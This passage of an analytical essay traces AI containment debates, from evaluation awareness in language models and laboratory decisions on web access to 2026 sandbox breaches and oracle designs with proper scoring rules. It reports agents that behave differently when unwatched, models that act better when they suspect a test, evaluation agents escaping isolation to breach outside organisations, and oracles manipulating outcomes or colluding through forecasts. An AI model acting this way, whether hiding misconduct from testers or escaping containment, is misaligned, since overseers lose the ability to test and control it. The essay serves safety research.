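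One environment, the absent supervisor, comes close to Cannell's worry about judgement. The agent can reach its goal by a long route or by a forbidden shortcut. A supervisor punishes the agent for taking the shortcut but is absent from some episodes, and the agent can see when. The hidden score penalizes the shortcut in every episode. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, and both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

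These agents knew nothing about humans, computers or tests. A visible cue that went with punishment was enough for them to learn, during training, to behave differently when watched. This is a problem for the simbox, because hiding the concept of a test does not prevent such learning. Operators would also have to remove every cue that distinguishes watched occasions from the others.

Leike and colleagues called their environments "minimal safety checks". An algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple environment is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated world, but passing is very weak evidence that it is safe. The environments are also too simple to reveal anything like altruism.

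Language models posed the opposite problem, because they may have read about the test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes repeating the gridworld tests with language models in place of the original agents. The researchers told each model only the grid, its identity and the available moves. They left out the objectives, rewards and safety rules because they feared that a model which recognised the environment would imitate safe behaviour. Cannell had wanted to keep all knowledge of the modern world from his agents, but these researchers could only leave information out of the prompt.

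### How often models recognise a test

Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as one or the other. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more evaluation-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both the models and the people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

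A model that can tell when asked whether it is being tested might never raise the question unprompted. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 to reason from written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking an instruction, and its rate of covert action across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that awareness of a test reduced covert action and unawareness increased it. In one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Some of the apparent improvement in conduct may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being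 tested.

Developers now report the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and risks. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. According to the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research saw early versions of the model voice so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

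Counting such remarks misses cases where a model detects a test but doesn't mention it, so researchers also examine the model's internal activity. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a common method. The researchers took 203 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair labelled as evaluation and the other as deployment, and recorded the model's internal activity at each layer. They then subtracted the average activity for deployment prompts from the average for evaluation prompts to get a direction, called a probe. The further the activity on a new prompt points along that direction, the more strongly it signals that the prompt is a test.

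In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), researchers applied probes to 35 models whose weights are public. The best score, 0.86 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, came from a small Llama model with about one billion parameters. The signal was typically strongest a little before the middle of the network. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model acts on it. The researchers had to intervene strongly, across several layers, before the model's behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to study the gap between internal information and behaviour by comparing the internal signal with what models say, and following both through successive stages of one model family's training.

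### A correct prediction without a number

Models well short of superintelligence now recognize some staged tests and behave better when they do. The critics of 2010 can fairly claim to have foreseen this, since they said that a clever enough system would see through a staged world.

The same results support Cannell, however. He had warned that awareness of the simulation would spoil the test, and had proposed withholding the knowledge that makes such awareness possible. The models that can tell when they are being tested learned from the material he wanted to withhold. Their success shows that tests of internet-trained models are hard to disguise, but it is only weak evidence about an agent that has never learned what a computer is.

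The critics also could not have said how useful a test remains when a model sometimes recognizes it, because that depends on the size of the effect. If a model misbehaves at a rate *p* when it does not suspect a test, never misbehaves when it does, and suspects a test in a share *a* of trials, testers will observe a rate of (1 − *a*)*p*. When *a* is 20.6%, the true rate is about 1.26 times the observed one, which is a tolerable error. When *a* is 95%, the true rate is 20 times the observed one. The objection that a model would see through the test applies in both cases, but the test is nearly useless only in the second. This calculation assumes that testers can detect all the awareness and that tempting situations arouse no more suspicion than harmless ones. Both assumptions are doubtful, and checking them takes further experiments.

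### Whether the reception cost anything

There were other rejections besides the early, flat one on circumvention grounds. Other commenters in 2010 said that AI designs were off-topic on a forum about human rationality. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Closing the feedback loop on AI safety research*, a commenter thought simulation probably had some use for safety but called an adequate sandbox "prima facie intractable". In *Blog post review* (2022), a sympathetic blogger suspected that many readers of the long 2022 post gave up before its best sections, which came near the end.

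Cannell is the only person the dismissal might have deterred. After the criticism, he described his 2010 post as an interesting thought experiment rather than a plan, and he did not publish the full proposal until 2022. But from the start he had expected the necessary technology to arrive between roughly 2020 and 2030, so he did not give up an experiment he could have run at the time. Researchers at DeepMind had the means to build test worlds and did so.

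Simple gridworld tests could have been run decades earlier, but nobody in the 2010 thread objected to those. A text-based simbox became practical only around 2020, with capable language models. The commenter who called the neglect of boxing the alignment community's largest failure meant simboxing, and the complaint is partly fair for the years since 2020. But a serious trial would require training a general agent without modern text. Companies had a cheaper and more profitable way to build capable systems, and their choice to use it explains the missing experiment better than a hostile comment thread does.

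The later measurements bear on a different question from the one disputed in 2010, because they were made on weaker systems that already have a concept of a test. They are still useful because developers can use them to judge when a reassuring result deserves little trust. Nobody could have made them on language models much before 2020, so the dismissal could have delayed them by a few years at most, and there is no sign that it did.

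## Containment at the AI laboratories, 2021 to 2026

The laboratories published their reasons for giving models access to the internet, and critics published objections at the time. These records are better evidence than anyone's memory about whether the companies felt any pressure to contain their models.

### WebGPT

OpenAI presented WebGPT in December 2021 as a way to make language models more accurate. GPT-3 often invented facts, and references make answers easier for human raters to check. OpenAI reported that WebGPT's best answers beat those of its human demonstrators in 56% of comparisons.

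In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues (2021) devoted a section to the risks of web access. They wrote, for example, that a model able to fill in online forms might happen to edit Wikipedia so that a reliable-looking page supported its answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior. They had therefore let WebGPT affect the outside world only by sending queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine and following existing links. They granted that a capable enough system could extend these privileges, but judged WebGPT far too weak to do so. They also wrote that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with its capabilities, even during training.

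OpenAI considered containment and built a loose form of it. A forum commenter pointed out that on many real sites, clicking a link can log a user out or delete a file. OpenAI also acknowledged that following links can have side effects, and said it was working on internal safeguards.

Critics still objected to WebGPT. One blogger called keeping an AI off the internet rule number one and asked whether OpenAI could at least pretend to take precautions. A reader replied that there had to be a line somewhere, and that OpenAI had explained why it thought WebGPT was on the safe side.

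The fullest argument took place on LessWrong in 2022. The main critic feared what the work would lead to, but did not think GPT-3 with a browser was dangerous. The concern was that reinforcement learning on the live internet rewards a model for acting like an agent in a setting where many of its actions cannot be undone. The critic accepted that boxing was costly but still wanted OpenAI to do it, because other developers would copy the company.

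Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's leaders, had already replied to this kind of worry in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He argued that the more capable a model is, the less access it needs to do harm. A box therefore has to be very tight to add much safety, and one that tight hinders research to a degree that is hard to justify. He also saw some benefit in encountering unintended behaviour early, while the stakes were low. The critic could not follow the first argument, since a model that can do great harm with little access seems to call for more restriction.

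Paul Christiano, who had proposed cryptographic boxes in 2010, sided with Hilton. He and Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, had suggested the WebGPT project. Christiano argued that a developer could get the same amount of useful work from a very intelligent model in a tight box or from a less intelligent one with more freedom. He preferred the second as the safer option because he thought most of the danger came from intelligence. An AI clever enough to be dangerous with web access could probably do harm without it, he wrote, and a laboratory that relied on a box to hold such an AI would be one leak away from catastrophe. He thought some kinds of boxing were useful, especially in the details of how developers set up training, but that a ban on browsing was among the least useful.

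Christiano added that WebGPT's developers had asked him early on whether the risks were significant, and that he had thought the case for going ahead was overwhelming. He believed the research probably would not have happened if someone had made a more convincing argument that it was harmful.

This is the best evidence that a dismissal of boxing influenced a laboratory's decision. People with the power to restrict a model asked Christiano, a safety researcher, for advice, and his reasons included a version of the circumvention dismissal. The evidence is limited, because Christiano was guessing what his colleagues would have done, and most of his case rested on a comparison of downsides that would hold even if a ban on browsing did some good. Facebook AI Research had also connected a language model to a search engine six months earlier, though with less freedom to explore. Stopping WebGPT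 would have removed one such model, but the idea would still have been available to others.

The 2022 argument also suggests that boxing had few advocates inside the companies. One participant could not name anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind. The critic disagreed, having heard several researchers describe plans that depended on denying internet access or long-term memory to AIs they did not fully trust. The two may have meant different things by "boxing", since a developer can keep a model offline during training without expecting it to try to escape.

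### Plugins

In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins that let ChatGPT act through other companies' services. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that users had been asking for them since ChatGPT's launch, and that a model that only produces text needs something else to carry out its instructions. The company also wanted to study the safety problems in real use, starting with a small group of customers.

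OpenAI contained some ChatGPT plugins much more tightly than others. The read-only browser ran separately from the rest of the company's systems. The code interpreter ran programs behind a firewall with no internet access. OpenAI admitted that this made the interpreter less useful but thought it was the right initial choice. Other plugins connected ChatGPT to outside services such as Instacart, which delivers groceries, and Zapier, which links thousands of applications. Before the launch, testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions.

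Within weeks, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, objected in its *AI Safety Newsletter #1* that plugins directly contradicted a prominent proposal for controlling an advanced system, which was to keep it in a box that lets out only written text. The Center also warned that developers of less safe models could use the same infrastructure. A week before the launch, Jan Leike, who had worked on the gridworlds at DeepMind and now led OpenAI's alignment team, had publicly questioned whether it was wise to rush language models into the whole economy.

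The launch went ahead despite the objections, and about a week later Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier. The Center thought OpenAI's decision had probably pressured Anthropic to follow. This episode is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody was arguing for boxes. A defender of the claim can say that a newsletter is far from an organised campaign, and that by 2023 the precedent was more than a year old.

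### Agents and the commercial explanation

From 2024 the laboratories sold agents with general access to tools. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Anthropic argued, much as Hilton had, that it was better to begin dealing with the safety problems before models could do catastrophic harm. Hilton had also thought that developers should consider carefully before training models on tasks that require real effects on the world, and booking travel and buying groceries, which these agents are meant to do, are tasks of that kind.

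Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had by then given a different explanation for the lack of boxes. He had long been more optimistic about boxing than most people on LessWrong, because a designer can combine many independent safeguards and the AI doesn't know what they are. In 2023 he lost that optimism because he no longer believed that people would use boxing well, or even try to. He said that no technical argument had changed his mind. Microsoft had put what appeared to be GPT-4 into its Bing search engine with internet access, and free software let anyone do the same with an open model. He expected companies to connect the first AGIs to the internet immediately, and probably while still training them.

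If commercial value determines which restrictions companies keep, they should keep those that lose them little business and drop those that customers notice. The plugins fit this pattern quite well. OpenAI kept its code interpreter in a sandbox, and the main uses it listed for that tool were mathematics, data analysis and file conversion, which don't need the internet. It let tools reach the outside world when customers wanted them for that purpose. If a lack of pressure had been the whole explanation, OpenAI would have had little reason to confine the interpreter.

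Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that even if OpenAI designed its agents to keep a person involved, competition would push the company to compromise, and users would do their best to undo the restrictions.

Public pressure could still have mattered by making some launches more expensive or embarrassing, but only if it outweighed customer demand and the fear of falling behind. The objections of 2021 to 2023 were far too weak to do that.

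### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news service, described those evaluations as misconfigured.

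OpenAI had tried to isolate these agents, although Millidge had doubted that companies would attempt to box their systems. His prediction that companies would not do it well was more accurate.

More work on containment might have prevented misconfigurations. A security engineer needs no theory of superintelligence to check whether a test environment can reach the internet, and can do it with a weak model or none at all. To that extent, the breaches suggest that the laboratories had neglected ordinary engineering.

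People who expected boxes to fail can draw the opposite lesson, because these systems got out even though none was a superintelligence. A wrong setting that everyone believes is correct is a good example of a hole nobody thought to block. In an online discussion of one escape, a commenter argued that a perfect sandbox is possible but so hard to build that people keep getting it wrong. Another replied that the models people find most useful often need the internet anyway.

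The breaches involved misconfigured boxes, so they give little evidence of whether a well-built box would hold. They are better evidence about the boxes that companies build in a hurry, which are the ones that matter until somebody builds better ones. The breaches also undermine the idea that containment problems begin only with superintelligence.

### Pauses and safety cases

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had already paused internal access to a model that worked on tasks for long periods, after the model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI built new evaluations from these failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

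In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment had become more urgent because of the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's Critical level of hacking ability. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI now halts any process that sets off a security alert unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a broader pause on tool use by its most capable models, in both training and testing, after an agent got past network restrictions during a training run.

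OpenAI's "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" (September 2026) makes containment one of three pillars. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI's proposal applies them to training, before a model reaches any customer.

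Nakano and colleagues had recommended something similar in 2021, writing that the burden of proof should rise with capability even during training. OpenAI made it a central part of a safety proposal only after its agents had broken into another company's systems. Research on control, which means keeping untrusted models in check, has grown since 2023, and Singapore AISI's report on AI safety research, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), now gives it its own main heading.

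These pauses are some evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because they slowed the companies in a race that both wanted to win. They are also evidence against the idea that the companies only lacked arguments for containment. OpenAI had heard the case for it several times by 2023, but acted on it at this scale only after an incident of its own.

### Could any box hold a superintelligence?

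Better engineering would have prevented some of these breaches, but the dismissers' claim was about superintelligence. Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater challenged that claim in the 2025 RAND report, and they summarise their argument in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They argue that even a superintelligence has to obey limits set by computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers may be able to build safeguards on those limits.

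In their illustration, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, the defenders add layers of protection. They take their keys offline, block radio signals with metal shielding, and adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, in case AIvan can break any code that depends on a hard calculation, they use a one-time pad.

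To use a one-time pad, Alice writes her message *m* as a string of *n* bits and flips each bit where a secret key *k* of *n* random bits has a 1. She sends the result, *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*. For every possible message *m′* of that length, exactly one key, *c* ⊕ *m′*, would have produced *c*, and all keys are equally likely. However intelligent AIvan is, reading *c* therefore gives it no reason to change its beliefs about the message, or in symbols, P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*).

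AIvan could still try to persuade someone to reveal the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that defenders can require several people to act together. If an AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of five guards, and their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the same argument works on everyone or no one, the chance is still 30%. Yudkowsky had suggested a version of the game with a committee of gatekeepers, which could have given some early evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

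The commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum who welcomed the return of containment thought this part of the report was the strongest, but wasn't sure that the chance could be made so small. They regarded most of the other safeguards as already broken. The Stuxnet worm had crossed an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from any network, and people can be manipulated into opening a shielded room or giving up a key. Limiting bandwidth may not help if an AI needs very little of it. The commentator also thought that hardening the world's infrastructure would take years, too long if take-off is fast, and that an AI with new weapons might not need to break any codes.

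Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to protect the systems that an AI might attack, whereas a box surrounds the AI. The commentator did think their approach had one large advantage, because unlike a box, it would also work against an AI whose owner had released it on purpose.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater make a good argument against the view that a superintelligence could do anything. Their own position is a hypothesis, though, and the one-time pad solves an easier problem than boxing does, because it only has to keep a message from outsiders, while a useful boxed AI has to send its answers to people who can read them. A mathematical guarantee also holds only while people follow the procedure. During the Second World War, Soviet code-makers reused pages of their pads, and American analysts read some of the messages as a result. The failures of 2026 were closer to this kind of procedural mistake than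 to any limit of physics.

### Whether more pressure would have helped

The people who rejected boxing in these decisions did so less absolutely than Yudkowsky had in 2008. Hilton and Christiano thought that a ban on browsing would add too little safety to justify its drawbacks, partly because a dangerous AI could manage without a browser. The WebGPT decision is the only one that such reasoning can be shown to have influenced. A different answer from Christiano might have delayed the project or tightened its restrictions, and perhaps led to earlier work on containing models that use tools.

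From 2021, when such models became available, engineers could have attacked their own test environments, published how often isolation failed, and found some of the wrong settings before more capable models did. This work is a better candidate for useful research lost to delay than anything in the earlier debates about boxing, since the laboratories had the staff, money and systems to do it. But the early dismissals explain little of the loss after 2022. By then critics were publicly asking for containment, and the companies had commercial reasons to move quickly.

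The missing tests would have served a narrower purpose than settling whether a box could hold a superintelligence, and Christiano's argument gives some reason to discount that purpose. He wanted developers to build an AI that would not attack them if they stopped watching it, and he thought the choice of what to train mattered far more than web access. He may be right about the larger risk, but developers still have to test a model to learn whether it is such an AI, and the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing.

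## Oracle AI: from a 2008 objection to scoring rules for predictors

A box restricts an AI from the outside, whatever the AI is trying to do. People who proposed an oracle hoped it would need less confinement, because a system whose only purpose was to answer questions would seem to have no reason to escape. Yudkowsky heard the proposal so often that he wrote a standard reply, most of which is not about escape.

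### "Dreams of Friendliness"

People usually told Yudkowsky that an oracle would not need to be Friendly because it would not need any goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, posted in August 2008, he answered roughly as follows:

1. Good answers are hard to find. Almost every possible arrangement of a computer's memory is useless, and a superintelligent oracle has to reach one of the very few that are not. It must plan what to learn, extract what matters from its data, pick one answer from all the possible ones and, he assumed, improve its own code.
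2. Hitting such a small target takes powerful optimisation, a search for whatever does best by some standard. The oracle therefore has at least the goal of answering questions, and that goal leads to others, such as getting more information.
3. People overlook this because they judge by how answering feels to them. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" isn't aware of pursuing a goal, but the answer depended on an evolved brain and on a watch that somebody designed.
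4. Powerful optimisation has side effects. Natural selection optimised humans only for leaving descendants, and they went on to alter much of the Earth's land. A badly specified oracle might fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions that are quick to answer.
5. Nobody knows how to state the rule "have no effects except through your answers". Every computation moves electrons, a spinning disk exerts a slight gravitational pull outside the room, and chaotic physics can magnify such disturbances. If every forbidden effect counts as infinitely bad, so does every option, and the rule gives no guidance. An exception for answers given "the way the programmers meant them" relies on a category that comes naturally to people but perhaps not to a machine.
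6. Building an oracle that behaves as people imagine is therefore a large part of the Friendly AI problem.

The circumvention dismissal takes up one paragraph of the argument. When the imagined questioner suggests a solid box, Yudkowsky cites the AI-box experiment and adds that humans are not secure systems. The rest of the argument concerns how hard an oracle is to specify, so it would stand without that paragraph. The argument is an early version of the steering claim when read as advice about what to work on.

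Yudkowsky also conceded, "I'm not saying that you couldn't build an Oracle", but he thought getting one to work as imagined was a big problem in its own right. In a comment, he said that every year or so he reconsidered how much safety the idea would provide, because Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher with whom he did not disagree lightly, thought it might be important. He thought the proper name was "Friendly Oracle AI", since the builder would still have to do all the theoretical work. These remarks are much milder than his dismissal of boxing two months later.

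The weakest step is from optimisation to goals. Producing a good answerer may take a great deal of optimisation, but the finished answerer need not pursue any goal. Most of a language model's optimisation happens in training, before anyone asks it a question, when an algorithm adjusts it to predict text. One commenter in 2008 thought that an oracle that predicted its next input would probably arrive before one that answered questions. But developers have since trained such predictors further with rewards, which brings back some of the goal-seeking that Yudkowsky had in mind.

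### A discouraging review that recommended more work

Bostrom's interest led to a long paper, *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), which he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They reviewed three kinds of control methods. Physical methods isolate the oracle or reset it between questions. Epistemic methods control what it knows or believes, for instance by keeping it in a virtual world. Motivational methods shape its goals, for instance by limiting them to a short period or a small region of space.

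The three authors found the exercise generally discouraging. They recommended physical controls in every case but did not think they were enough, and they warned against relying on a virtual world. Motivational control looked more promising, but it would require a much better understanding of how an AI's motives work.

They agreed with Yudkowsky about most of the difficulties but, unlike him, concluded that there were strong grounds for research on oracles. They argued that keeping an oracle accurate and contained is a simpler problem than making an AI safe to act freely, and that more tools are available for it. Hardly anyone had studied these tools, so a little effort might achieve a lot.

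### A forecast that causes a bank run

Even a truthful oracle with no wish to escape can do harm, because publishing a forecast can change the event. Here is an invented illustration. An oracle publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and its reward is higher the smaller its squared error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the oracle publishes a figure below 50%, or nothing at all, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it publishes a higher figure, they panic and the chance is 99%. Its expected squared error is then:

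- for a forecast of 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- for a forecast of 99%: 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

An oracle that maximises its accuracy causes the bank run by predicting it. Its forecast is honest, because 99% is the correct probability once depositors have read it. Squared error is a reasonable way to judge forecasters because it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the event gets the best expected score by reporting an honest belief. But scores under such a rule are better when events are more predictable, and an oracle with influence can make events more predictable.

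Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, removed this incentive with what they called a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens, compares it with the hidden answer and pays the reward. On all other occasions the oracle gets nothing and shuts down before people read what it wrote. If *F* is the quantity in question, *o* the answer and *S* a proper scoring rule, the reward is

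*R* = *I*ᴱ × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*ᴱ is 1 when the device erases the answer and 0 when it does not. The oracle must choose its answer without knowing which will happen. Only erased answers earn anything, and an erased answer cannot affect *F*, so the best choice is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads it. In the bank example, the oracle says 5%.

The same formula removes the oracle's incentive to escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, as a worst case, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message it could write would get it released. Writing that message gains the oracle nothing, because either nobody reads the message or the oracle has already shut down without a reward. Designers therefore only have to prevent a message's effect on its readers from changing the oracle's reward. They don't have to foresee every means of escape, which is the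 requirement behind the circumvention dismissal, or define "no effects on the world", which Yudkowsky had considered so hard.

### What the counterfactual oracle gives up

A counterfactual oracle is useful only for questions that a machine can score without human help. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it will say whether a medical treatment works only if someone actually tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The scoring system must also resist tampering, and people must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then base its forecast on the second one's influence.

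Learning is slow, too. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the operators must ask 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 lessons.

The answer may also be wrong if people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors saw it, the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The only published forecast that would have come true for that company is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast.

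For some purposes, an oracle should predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want self-defeating prophecies, which tell them what will happen if they do nothing so that they can prevent it. It also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the AI uses for planning, so operators don't have to discard real answers.

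Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe. The list can be as short as yes and no. People always read its answer, so its answers can still be self-fulfilling. It is therefore best for questions whose correct answer does not change when people read it.

The oracle's reward must depend only on its current answer, because a series of harmless answers might add up to a harmful message. Suppose that any message of up to five bits is safe, and that someone wants to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten bits. Asking two oracles for five bits each would defeat the purpose of the five-bit limit unless the operators can settle the first oracle's reward before running the second.

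Both designs' guarantees hold only if the AI cares about nothing but the stated reward, and training might produce an AI that cares about something else. The part of Yudkowsky's objection that still applies is that someone has to give the machine a specified goal and no other.

Other work on oracles continued alongside these designs. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) proposed starting with oracles limited to mathematics. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes on LessWrong for good questions to ask his two kinds of oracle, since a safe oracle is of little use without them.

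### Performative prediction

Social scientists worried about forecasts that affect their own outcomes long before anyone proposed an oracle AI. Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in the 1940s. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, studied when a public forecast can still come true after people react to it. Such a forecast is a *fixed point*, meaning that publishing it produces exactly the probability it states. Researchers who studied scoring rules mostly set the problem aside. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy explicitly assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event.

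Machine-learning researchers took up the subject after Juan Perdomo and colleagues published *Performative Prediction* (2020). The paper covers any model whose use changes the data it is later applied to, such as a crime forecast that changes where police patrol, and distinguishes two kinds of solution. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data that its own use produces. In the bank example, forecasts of 5% and 99% are both stable, but only 99% is optimal.

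Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, brought this theory back to oracles. They counted a forecast as honest if it was a fixed point, meaning that it matches the true probability after it is published. They found that an oracle that maximises its expected score generally would not report an honest forecast, even when only one exists. For example, if publishing a forecast *p* makes the true probability 0.36 + 0.4*p*, the only honest forecast is 60%, with an expected squared error of 0.24. But if the oracle publishes 80%, the true probability becomes 68% and the expected squared error falls to 0.232. The oracle scores better by exaggerating because this makes the event more predictable.

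Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the oracle's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues could design a rule that brings the oracle's best report as close to honesty as they liked. But the rule penalises some errors far more heavily than others. A human expert scored this way might have millions of dollars at stake on a forecast near two thirds and a few cents on one near a half. If several honest forecasts exist, the rule still favours the highest or the lowest. They also proved that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty.

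They also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes. The average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities that resulted was 0.10. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had used a simpler two-outcome model to show that proper rules can reward manipulation, and had constructed a class of rules that did not.

Oesterheld and colleagues made the more practical suggestion of changing how the oracle learns. If each training step treats the outcome as given and only moves the forecast closer to it, under suitable conditions the process settles on an honest forecast without choosing the most predictable one. This gives some reassurance about models trained on past data. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) lists ways the incentive could still return. A model might learn to search among possible forecasts for the one with the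 best expected score, or developers might keep the models whose forecasts came true.

### Two forecasters with opposed scores

Operators can often avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by asking what would happen under each action open to them. The forecast affects events only through the action they choose, so it has no further influence once they specify the action. But the oracle can still influence which action they choose. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this problem in 2010 in work on markets that guide decisions, and Hudson repeats their example.

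Suppose a company will pick whichever of two projects a forecaster says is more likely to succeed. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the chosen project's actual outcome. If it reports both chances honestly, the company picks A and the forecaster's expected score is ln 0.5, about −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance but reports B honestly, the company picks B and the expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, about −0.56. The company ends up with the worse project and doesn't discover the lie, because it never tries A.

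Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Switching to the more predictable project raises all their scores equally, so none of them gains a larger reward. If one forecaster gives A a falsely poor forecast, another can give an accurate one, and a company that acts on the most favourable forecast will choose A. Hudson proved that all equilibria of this game lead to the best action. He also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

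He tested the scheme on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately trained them to exploit their influence over the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became more accurate about the actions they steered the user towards but less accurate overall, and the user's benefit soon stopped growing. With it, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. The scheme also trained manipulation out of networks that had already learned it, and one version did this faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

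The proofs assume that the forecasters have the same information and care only about their scores. The second assumption matters more for a dangerous AI. Two copies that both aimed to mislead the company would lose no points as long as they told the same lie, because they would tie at zero, just as they would if both told the truth.

Boeken and colleagues extended the theory to cases where no correct forecast exists. In their stylised example, a forecast of many Covid-19 infections leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few lets the virus spread. Either forecast is wrong, but the conditional forecasts "many without distancing" and "few with it" are both right. They proved that ordinary scoring rules don't always reward correct forecasts, even when the forecasts are conditional.

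One of their solutions is to score an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities that result from it, which removes the bonus for predictability. In the bank example, however, forecasts of 5% and 99% would both score perfectly, so the oracle would have no incentive to cause or avoid the run. A counterfactual oracle would definitely forecast 5%.

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecaster is doing good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can cause the greatest possible prediction error while passing very demanding tests of calibration, which check, for example, that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for stable forecasts itself, arguing that every applied model changes the world it describes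 and that institutions should respond by supervising models continuously.

### Influence that grows with use

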